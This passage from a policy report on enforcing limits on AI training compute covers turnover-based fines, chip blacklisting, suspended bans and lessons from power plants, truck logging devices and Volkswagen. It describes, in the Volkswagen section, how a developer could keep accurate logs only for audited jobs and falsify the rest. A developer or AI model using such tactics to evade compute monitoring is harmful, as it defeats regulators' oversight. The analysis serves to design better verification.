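Current law protects such engineers unevenly. California's frontier AI act protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and Illinois uses nearly the same definition. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster could be the first to see that the log was false, but she might not qualify and would then have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

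## Company-wide fines and blacklisting

A company can try again with other staff and chips after one of its models is deleted or one of its executives is jailed. Legislators in several fields therefore also penalize the whole company, through fines that grow with its size or limits on what it may buy and where it may sell. These penalties can cost a developer far more than a fine for one training run. They also hurt people who had no part in the violation, and governments are often reluctant to use them.

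### Why the penalty moves to the whole firm

If a regulator proves a quarter of all violations, a developer with three proven violations has probably broken the limit about a dozen times. A larger fine for each proven violation could in theory make up for the ones the regulator misses, but the first such fine would use up the $5 billion that the hypothetical firm can pay, so a second could not deter it.

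Concealment by managers does more damage because the regulator relied on them for every other report. If falsified records cut the chance of proof from 72 to 20 percent, the fine needed without forfeiture rises from about $2.8 billion to $10 billion. A fine of any size may still leave the same managers in charge of the log.

Some violations would also gain the firm so much that no fine it could pay would deter them. But a ban on buying chips or selling models would penalize the firm beyond the cash it has, by taking away some of its future profits. Investors value the hypothetical firm at $200 billion, mostly for those profits.

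A fine could draw on the same value if the company paid it in shares. The legal scholar John Coffee proposed this "equity fine" in 1981. To collect $8 billion from a company worth $200 billion, the government would take new shares equal to 4 percent of the total. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, and the company would keep its cash for wages and electricity. The share price would probably drop when the violation became public, so a court should set the percentage after the drop. The government should also sell the shares quickly, since otherwise it would profit from the success of a firm it regulates.

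### Fines set by turnover

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches its duties under the act, gives the Commission false or incomplete information, or refuses to let it evaluate a model. A provider could therefore be fined for lying to the Commission about the compute used in a large training run, although the size of the run is not itself a violation.

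If the same maximum applied to a training limit and the hypothetical firm had a turnover of $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million, less than a third of the $2 billion the firm hopes to gain. That fine alone wouldn't deter the firm even if it were certain to be caught. If the firm also had to forfeit the full gain, the regulator would need a 77 percent chance of catching it to deter it.

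| Annual turnover | Largest fine under Article 101 | Detection needed without forfeiture | Detection needed with full forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 million euros | 15 million euros | Not achievable | 99% |
| $5 billion | $150 million | Not achievable | 93% |
| $20 billion | $600 million | Not achievable | 77% |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 67% | 40% |
| $300 billion | $9 billion | 22% | 18% |

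Every row assumes the same $2 billion gain, so the wide range of results shows that turnover is a poor guide to what a violation is worth. A research company that sells nothing risks a fine of 15 million euros, even if it expects a decisive lead. A developer owned by one of the largest technology companies might risk more than $9 billion for the same run, if the Commission counted the parent's turnover. Using the previous year's figure also favours fast-growing firms. If a developer's revenue triples every year, 3 percent of last year's turnover is only 1 percent of this year's.

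Other EU laws set higher maximum fines. Competition law allows up to 10 percent of turnover, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, allows up to 20 percent for some repeat offences. A 20 percent fine would be $4 billion for the hypothetical firm. That would deter it at a detection probability of 50 percent without forfeiture or 33 percent with it. A combination of auditors, inventories and whistleblowers might achieve such detection rates.

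The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have fined anyone by early December. That is weak evidence of how it will use the power, because large EU competition cases often take years.

### What a firm loses when others stop dealing with it

A ban on new chips hurts a firm most when its stock of chips is growing quickly. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a firm barred from new chips for a year ends up with a quarter of the compute it would have had. If a tenth of its chips also fail and it can't replace them, it ends up with about 23 percent. Gan assumes that research speed scales with the square root of compute, so the firm's research would then run at a little under half the speed it would have reached.

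The ban does much less to limit what the firm can do with the chips it already has. A fleet of 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, long before a lack of replacement chips makes much difference. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, 73 percent of the chips would still work after three years. A ban is therefore a strong deterrent for a developer planning to compete for another decade, but a weak one for a developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead. The latter could also buy extra chips before starting the forbidden run. Licences that expire would let a regulator limit installed chips too, but they still need research and development.

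A firm that rents its chips is more exposed to blacklisting than one that owns them, because the cloud company can end its access at once. But some cloud companies are also large investors in the developers they host, so they may be slow to cut those developers off without a legal order.

Losing a market may cost a developer less than the revenue it earned there. The AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. If the hypothetical firm makes a quarter of its sales there, it would lose $5 billion of revenue a year, eight times the largest fine under Article 101. But Anthropic has reported more demand than it could serve, and a developer with unmet demand could use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere and recover much of the revenue. Losing government contracts is an even weaker threat to a firm that earns most of its money from private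 customers. American agencies can bar a contractor from new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years, but the agencies would also lose access to the firm's models.

### The Entity List and Megaspeed

The United States already has a system for cutting companies off from advanced chips, though it is meant for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology that American export rules cover, and BIS often refuses. A committee of several government departments adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so a single department can keep a company on the list.

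The Megaspeed case shows how slow blacklisting can be. American officials began investigating the Singapore cloud company in 2024 over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's listing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

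Nvidia could act faster because a seller doesn't need a vote or a hearing to refuse a customer. For a developer that depends on its chips, Nvidia's list may be a more immediate threat than the government's. But Nvidia loses money whenever it refuses a sale, and it dropped Megaspeed only after officials had asked for records. By then Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. A training limit should therefore require sellers to refuse barred developers.

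The listing doesn't take away the chips Megaspeed already has. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, it is likely to make the company's data centres harder to expand and maintain, because suppliers need licences to send replacement parts. Malaysia may do more damage to the existing business. NextShark reports that the country will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If they comply, Megaspeed could lose the buildings and power supply even for chips it owns.

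People also disagreed about what the listing covered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out a footnote that extends some listings to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan. BIS told Gulf News (*Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*) that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* also reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers such chips, so any gap probably involves less powerful chips.

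A blacklisted business can continue under another name. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that former leaders of the server maker Sugon, which the United States blacklisted in 2019, formed a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers. The United States did not blacklist Nettrix until 2025. To prevent this, a ban on an AI developer would have to cover any company that took over its staff and models.

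The Entity List controls exports, so it wouldn't stop an American developer from buying chips for a data centre in Texas. A training limit within the US would need a separate law that bars sellers from supplying a domestic developer.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could often rent them in Southeast Asia. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries.

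The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips among several sites. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and 10^25 in a little over a year. A similar threshold could help enforce a limit of 10^25 but would be too high for the draft treaty's ceiling.

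A chip supplier must also get information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. A secretive data centre can therefore lose its chip supply before anyone has proved who its customers are.

A training limit could impose the same condition on developers, who would receive no new chips without an audited usage log. A company under investigation normally benefits from delay, but this condition would give it a reason to produce its records quickly. The regulator would still need a way to help honest companies that can't comply, for example because a privacy law forbids them to share certain records.

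The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts using them for restricted customers above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a new authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS is considering import and licensing restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and a place on the Entity List for those who evade the rule. These sanctions mainly threaten a company's future trade, because BIS can't switch off servers in other countries.

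Courts may not uphold all of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its controls didn't cover computing services, and that it supported a bill to let it control them, which Congress hasn't passed. BIS also now claims that an older rule has covered some rentals since 2023. It urges companies that broke the older rule to report themselves (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A training limit shouldn't rely on reinterpretations like this, because a penalty can't deter conduct that the company thought was legal at the time.

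Suppliers have nevertheless begun to act. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. After BIS issued the rule, TSMC and Samsung reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese companies, including phone makers. Large suppliers have a lot to lose and may refuse a doubtful sale without waiting for a penalty. This caution can easily extend to lawful trade, as the paused shipments of phone chips show.

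ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. In its model, each further 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks would set China's frontier compute back by just over a month by the end of 2028. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there.

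### Threats a government may not carry out

Even a ban that would cause a firm large losses can fail to deter it if the firm expects the government to back down. Let p be the chance of detection, L the firm's loss from a ban, and c the chance that the government imposes the ban once it has proved a violation. The expected penalty is then p × c × L. If a ban would cost the hypothetical firm $100 billion and the government has an 8 percent chance of imposing it, the ban deters as much as an $8 billion fine that the government always collects. If c falls to 4 percent and the chance of detection is 25 percent, the expected penalty is $1 billion, half of what is needed to deter a violation that would gain the firm $2 billion.

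The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shows how powerful a ban can be and how soon a government may lift it. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year ban on buying American exports, which would stay suspended as long as ZTE kept its promises. In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed the ban because ZTE had paid bonuses to employees it claimed to have disciplined. Within a month, ZTE said its main business operations had stopped.

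President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, and mentioned the loss of Chinese jobs. In June the company agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. It also accepted a compliance team chosen by the department and a new, suspended ten-year ban. The department lifted the original ban in July, after about three months.

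An AI developer might survive a ban like ZTE's for much longer. ZTE needed American parts for the products it was making each week, whereas a developer whose data centres were already full of chips could keep serving customers for years. ZTE had also promised not to break the rules again before it was banned, so even an explicit threat of ruin hadn't secured full compliance.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was ruined before the courts had finished with its case. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 for destroying documents, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients left, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm was left.

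Prosecutors became more cautious about charging large companies after this, though Andersen may be a poor guide to most of them. An auditor depends on its reputation and needs permission to practise, so a conviction is unusually destructive. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded company that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Severe fines for breaking a training limit need not destroy a developer, but a long ban on chips might.

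Governments would be especially reluctant to ruin a leading AI developer. Public services may run on its models, few other companies can replace it, and a foreign rival may benefit from its collapse. An episode at Nvidia suggests how strong such pressures can be. Its chief executive resigned in November 2026 after a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors. This wasn't a penalty, but developers will have noticed how far a government may go to help a company it considers important, and they also have a reason to make themselves hard to replace.

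### Penalties between a fine and ruin

A government is more likely to use a penalty that it can apply in parts. A suspended ban, like ZTE's, lets a company keep operating as long as it meets certain conditions. These should be easy to check, such as declaring every cluster and keeping complete logs. The first breach could bring a short ban rather than a seven-year one, which would make the threat easier for the company to believe.

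A court-appointed monitor works inside the company, reads its records and reports to the court or the regulator. If this raises the chance of proving the next violation from 25 to 80 percent, the fine needed to deter the hypothetical firm falls from $8 billion to $2.5 billion, which the firm can pay. Monitors therefore suit companies whose managers have falsified records. The court should choose the monitor and set the fee, because a monitor who depends on the company for future work may be as lenient as Gujarat's auditors were.

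A regulator could also reduce the company's compute for a fixed period. Suppose a rule normally allows 15 percent of compute for capability research, and the regulator cuts a violator's share to 5 percent for a year. Under the square-root assumption, research slows to 58 percent of its former pace, and the firm loses about five months of progress. At the earlier value of $400 million a month, the cut costs the firm $2 billion, less whatever the freed chips earn from customers. Without a monitor, the cut would have to last four years to equal an $8 billion fine, but about fifteen months would be enough if a monitor raised detection to 80 percent.

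Enforcing this cut relies on the violator's own log, but a regulator can check a quota on new chips against sellers' records. The United States has already used this kind of quota in export licensing. A January 2026 policy in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the quantity sold for use in the United States. If a developer's fleet would otherwise quadruple in a year, a quota of half the planned deliveries would leave it with 63 percent of the compute and 79 percent of the research speed it expected. The developer could keep serving existing customers, and the regulator could restore the full quota if the developer won an appeal.

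### What export penalties show about deterrence

Recent American fines for illegal technology exports have been large. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipments through a South Korean subsidiary to a blacklisted Chinese company. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) calls this the second-largest standalone penalty in BIS's history. David Peters, who heads BIS enforcement, still complained to Congress that companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business".

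The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. This can be a serious threat for a large sale, since a seller that makes a 30 percent profit should obey if the chance of detection is at least 15 percent. But delay weakens the fine. The Cadence violations took place between 2015 and 2020, and the company paid about seven years after the middle of that period. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a seven-year delay raises the required chance of detection from 15 percent to about 40 percent.

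Smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so the penalties haven't stopped the trade. It is unclear how much larger the trade would be without them, because estimates of smuggling count the chips that got through, and there is no similar record of the sales that suppliers refused. Many smugglers also work through front companies with few assets, often outside the United States, so large fines do little to deter them. Established AI developers have offices, staff and property that a court can reach, so they should be easier to deter if the gain is the same. But a successful training run could be worth much more to them than a shipment of chips is to a smuggler.

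Smuggling would also weaken a blacklist, because a developer barred from buying chips could turn to the same dealers. The more the developer had already lost, the less another fine would deter it. The regulator would therefore have to keep inspecting companies after blacklisting them.

### Innocent affiliates and political favour

Blacklisting is hardest to enforce against a company with many subsidiaries, because if the ban covers only the named company, another part of the group can buy the chips. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) reports that this affected many thousands of additional companies. BIS (2025) then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, unless it extends the suspension.

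The Megaspeed listing raised a similar dispute. BIS included Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent money to Megaspeed through one of its companies. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is "erroneous", according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were, or might become, involved in diversion, as The Straits Times reports in *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It didn't need to prove a violation. That standard may help stop suspicious shipments quickly, but it is too low for punishing a developer with a long ban.

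Keeping the business running while removing those who control it can partly protect employees and customers. A court could order the sale of the company's lawful models and data centres to another operator, or let an administrator run them while customers found alternatives. However, very few companies would be able to run such models, and selling to one of them could concentrate the industry further.

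Officials with wide discretion can also spare a company for political reasons. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Department may have delayed acting on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that the government has held off blacklisting the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. The same discretion would let a government threaten a developer that criticised it or supported its opponents.

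Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. Deadlines like this make it harder for a government to protect a company by doing nothing, but they don't prevent it from punishing one without good reason. A regulator enforcing a training limit could be allowed to freeze new chip deliveries for 30 days on strong evidence, and then have to persuade a judge to extend the freeze. A wrongly accused developer would lose a month of deliveries, which it could survive much more easily than the years Andersen waited for its appeal.

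## What other monitored industries show

No government has yet enforced a training cap, so nobody knows how AI developers would respond to one. But governments have long required firms in other industries to put recorders on their own equipment, and have fined them based on the readings. The results range from nearly perfect compliance at American power plants to about seven years of undetected cheating at Volkswagen.

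### Power plants

The US Acid Rain Program has limited sulfur dioxide from power plants since 1995. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants can trade allowances or save them for later. After the year ends, every plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted.

Coal plants measure their emissions with instruments in the chimney. One instrument measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide and another measures the flow of gas, and multiplying the two gives the tons emitted each hour. The plants send these hourly figures to EPA every quarter. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2016), a paper by EPA staff first published in 2006, describes how the agency checks them. EPA's software looks for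 inconsistent readings, such as a unit whose heat input doesn't match the electricity it produced. Plants must also test their monitors against a reference method once or twice a year. If a monitor reads too low, the plant has to correct its reported emissions upward.

A plant without enough allowances must pay a fixed fine for every excess ton, without waiting for a demand. It also loses one future allowance for each excess ton. Congress set the fine at $2,000 a ton in 1990 and tied it to inflation, which brings it to $5,200 for 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Officials have no discretion over the amount and rarely need a court to collect it. Under the regulations in EPA's *Excess Emissions* (2015), an owner who pays the fine can still face further penalties for the same violation.

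In 2004 the owners of four of the program's 3,391 units exceeded their allowances by a total of 465 tons and paid about $1.4 million in fines. The missing allowances would have cost at most $139,500 at that year's auction prices, so the fines were about ten times what the owners had saved. They also had to give up allowances to cover the excess. Under the condition for fines with forfeiture, a 9 percent chance of detection would therefore have been enough to deter them, and the monitors made detection far more likely than that.

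*The U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Napolitano, Schreifels and colleagues, 2007) reports compliance above 99 percent every year, with fewer than 50 EPA employees running the program. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports 100 percent compliance in 2021 and emissions 94 percent below their 1990 level. These numbers come from the agency that runs the program, and the compliance rates show only that plants held enough allowances for the emissions they reported. Still, the cross-checks would make large-scale underreporting hard to keep up for decades.

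A more important reservation is that obeying was cheap. A plant that wanted to emit more could buy allowances, so it never gained more from a violation than the market price of the allowances it would have needed. By 2011, other pollution rules had made the cap nearly irrelevant and the price had collapsed. EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* records a clearing price of $2 a ton. The fine was then more than 1,500 times the cost of obeying, so even very poor monitoring would have been enough to deter violations.

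An AI developer under a training cap has no such alternative. A regulator could create one for a cap on total research compute by letting firms trade their allowances, which would limit the gain from cheating to the market price of the allowances. But the richest developer might then buy most of them and advance faster than its rivals. Trading makes no sense for a cap on single runs, because that cap is meant to stop everyone from training a model that exceeds it.

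### Filling gaps in the record

The program's treatment of missing data is easier to copy. When a monitor fails, the plant has to report a substitute value, and the worse the monitor's record, the less favourable that value is to the plant. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains the current rule for sulfur dioxide.

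| Share of hours with valid readings | Value for a short gap | Value for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
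| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could produce | The same |

The operator of a plant with pollution controls can use a lower value in the bottom two rows by showing that the controls were working during the gap. An honest operator with a good monitor therefore loses almost nothing from a brief failure, while an operator who neglects the monitor has to buy allowances for pollution that the plant may not have emitted.

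This is gentler than treating every missing GPU-hour as forbidden training, and a regulator could grade gaps in usage logs the same way. But the time limits would have to fit the cap. A fleet of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed can complete three runs of 10^24 FLOP in a 24-hour gap, so the American rule would be far too lenient for the draft treaty's limit. It would work much better for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because even if the same fleet's log were blank for 5 percent of the year, the fleet could perform only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the missing hours.

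Averages are also more reliable for estimating a power plant's emissions than a data centre's computing. A plant burning the same coal emits much the same amount from one hour to the next, but a developer can switch its chips to another job in the minute after the recorder stops.

EPA's experience with gas-flow monitors is an encouraging precedent for improving the accuracy of compute logs. Few plants had used the monitors before 1993, and it wasn't clear how accurate they could be. The agency allowed an error of 15 percent at first and announced that the limit would fall to 10 percent in 2000. Many commenters said the tighter standard was impossible to meet. By 2000 the average error was 3.3 percent, according to Schakenbach and colleagues. A regulator could likewise start with a loose standard for compute logs and announce a strict one years ahead, though a temporary research cap might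 expire before the strict standard applied.

The plants also pay the people who test their monitors, an arrangement that failed badly with auditors in Gujarat. EPA limits the risk by requiring notice of each test, so that officials can attend, and by auditing some plants with independent equipment. A plant representative must also certify the data under threat of fine or imprisonment. These precautions may be enough when a false reading saves a plant a few hundred dollars a ton, but they might not be enough for AI training, where a false record could hide a model worth billions.

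### Trucks

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. For decades they wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017 most long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

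Regulators enforced the mandate lightly at first. From April 2018, inspectors could order a driver without a device off the road for ten hours. Drivers and their employers can also be fined for false logs, but losing most of a working day penalizes the driver immediately, without a court case.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the mandate's effects in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using millions of roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared the months before the mandate with the periods of light and strict enforcement, and compared carriers of different sizes. Many large carriers had already installed the devices, so the mandate changed much less for them than for small firms and drivers who own their trucks.

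Drivers obeyed the hours rule much more often. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the mandate and by more than 50 percent under strict enforcement. But citations for unsafe driving rose, particularly at smaller carriers that were new to the devices. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that accidents rose by 11.6 percent among drivers who own their trucks and by 9 percent at carriers with 2 to 20 trucks.

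Drivers are usually paid by the mile. Once they could no longer add hours to make up for a delay, they could only cover the distance by driving faster. Scott gave this explanation in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, citing an increase in speeding tickets among small carriers. Criminologists call this pattern offence displacement, in which people prevented from breaking one rule break another.

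The evidence on accidents is weaker than the evidence on hours. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* gives weekly averages from an early version of the study: 1,717 accidents before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran through the winter, when roads are worse, so weather may explain part of the raw increase. The predicted benefit was also only about 35 fewer crashes a week, or 2 percent of the total, which could easily go undetected in five months of data. The safest conclusion is that compliance improved greatly but accidents did not visibly fall.

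The devices measured hours at the wheel, which lawmakers used as a proxy for tired driving, one cause of crashes. Training limits use compute as a similar proxy for dangerous abilities. A developer that can't use more compute has a stronger reason to turn to distillation or heavy inference, much as drivers sped up. It might also cut its safety tests if they counted toward the limit. Even a perfect record of FLOP wouldn't reveal any of this, so the regulator should also measure the abilities of models built under the cap and check whether safety testing has shrunk. It would learn more by introducing the rule in stages, because it could compare covered firms with those not yet covered.

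Europe's equivalent of the electronic log is the tachograph, which heavy trucks have carried for decades. It records speed and distance as well as hours, so an inspector can see whether a driver who obeyed the hours rule was hurrying. Each country sets its own penalties for violations. Some drivers make a moving truck appear parked by putting a magnet on the gearbox sensor that supplies the tachograph's readings. European regulators responded by requiring newer devices to compare the sensor's readings with a second, independent source of motion data. Usage logs that record AI chips as idle need the same kind of check, for example against the data centre's power meter.

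### Volkswagen

Carmakers must show that their cars meet emission limits before they can sell them in the United States. The laboratory test follows a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cheating began with cars from the 2009 model year and lasted until September 2015. It reportedly affected 11 million cars worldwide, about half a million of them in the United States.

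A research group, not EPA, uncovered the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesels. The International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to know how the cars met American limits that were stricter than Europe's, because it hoped Europe would adopt the same technology. *The Volkswagen Air Pollution Emissions Litigation* recounts that the council gave West Virginia University $69,000 to test some cars. The researchers drove them on ordinary roads with portable instruments and found that their emissions were far too high.

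Even then, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve them. The company admitted the truth only after EPA and California's regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators could withhold approval without proving fraud. This supports making new chip deliveries conditional on a complete usage log.

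In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is roughly $29,000 per car covered, although much of the money went to buying the cars back. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than 30 billion euros worldwide. The chief executive resigned within days of regulators announcing the emissions cheating in 2015, and American courts later sent two employees to prison.

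Throughout the cheating, American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or more than $18 billion in total. If cheating was worth $1,000 a car to the company, an invented but plausible figure, a 2.7 percent chance of detection should have been enough to deter it. The people responsible either thought the chance was smaller than that or didn't expect to pay the fine themselves. Either could also be true of people at an AI developer.

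Volkswagen controlled the engine's software and knew when the test would happen and what it would look like. A developer that writes its own logging software could similarly keep an accurate log of the jobs that auditors usually repeat and a false log of everything else. Firmware from the chip's manufacturer would normally be harder to corrupt, but Google designs its own AI chips, so the firm being checked could also supply the firmware. Someone other than the developer should write, or at least examine, the recording software. The regulator should also sample at random from ordinary operation, as the designs for weight snapshots and network taps already propose.

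Power plants also own their monitors, but they have a better record than carmakers. The main difference seems to be that their monitors run all year and the EPA can compare the readings with the electricity produced. The laboratory test for cars covered only about half an hour of driving, and there was nothing to compare the results with until researchers tested the cars on the road.

Outsiders will find it harder to repeat that discovery in AI. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it, but a university can't inspect a developer's data centre or test a model that the firm uses only internally. The regulator would have to provide that access. Given what $69,000 achieved in the Volkswagen case, a small research fund would be worthwhile if the law also let approved researchers run tests inside the data centres.

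### Fines and inspections across many industries

Three cases are too few to show whether penalties deter companies in general. The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. The paper calculated 80 effect sizes, which express on a common scale how much a measure reduced offending. It sorted the measures into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions such as fines and prison, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these.

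Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced violations by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Laws and punishments had no significant effect on their own. Combined measures reduced violations more, and more consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture, which they compare to responsive regulation. Under that approach, the regulator starts with advice and persuasion and turns to harsher penalties if a firm still refuses to comply.

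The evidence is limited. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, though it has high confidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by largely the same team. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), a reply by Braithwaite, the criminologist who developed responsive regulation, praises the Schell-Busey review as diligent but accepts that most of its tests have limits. The reviewers also complain that researchers define corporate crime in different ways. A result averaged over pollution, fraud and workplace safety may not hold for any one of them.

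The weak result for punishment also doesn't prove that fines are useless, because studies can measure only the fines that governments have imposed. Many of those were probably small compared with the gain, as export fines and the penalties in state AI laws are. An $8 billion fine for a training violation would be far outside the range they have measured. But the deterrence condition multiplies the fine by the chance of detection, so it predicts a weak result for punishment without inspection. The Acid Rain Program combined monitors, technical help and an automatic fine. Volkswagen faced a potentially enormous fine but could recognise the test. A legislature with little money to enforce a training limit should probably fund inspectors before raising the maximum fine.

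### How AI training compares

| | Power plants | Trucks | Volkswagen | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors measure the violation? | Yes, hour by hour | Hours yes, fatigue no | Yes, but only on the road | FLOP yes, purpose of the work often no |
| What does a violator gain? | Up to $300 a ton in 2004 | Pay for extra miles | Unknown, but it sold half a million cars in the US | Possibly billions of dollars |
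| How many firms or sites? | 1,135 plants in 2023 | Hundreds of thousands of carriers | A few dozen carmakers | Perhaps five to ten developers |
| Can the harm be undone? | Largely, with lower emissions later | No, once a crash has happened | Cars yes, pollution no | Only in part |

Measuring total emissions is enough to enforce sulfur dioxide limits because every ton a plant emits counts against its allowances. A FLOP is as definite a unit as a ton, but most of a developer's FLOP are legal, so a total wouldn't show whether the developer had broken a cap on the share of compute used for research. Such a cap is more like the rule on truck drivers, where the recorder also doesn't measure what the law is meant to control.

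The difference in gain is even larger. The hypothetical developer stands to make $2 billion from one forbidden run, about 14,000 times what the four overdrawn power units saved in 2004. It could therefore afford concealment that no power company would pay for, such as a second data centre or a full-time team of engineers to falsify logs. This makes Volkswagen a better guide than the power plants to how a developer might cheat.

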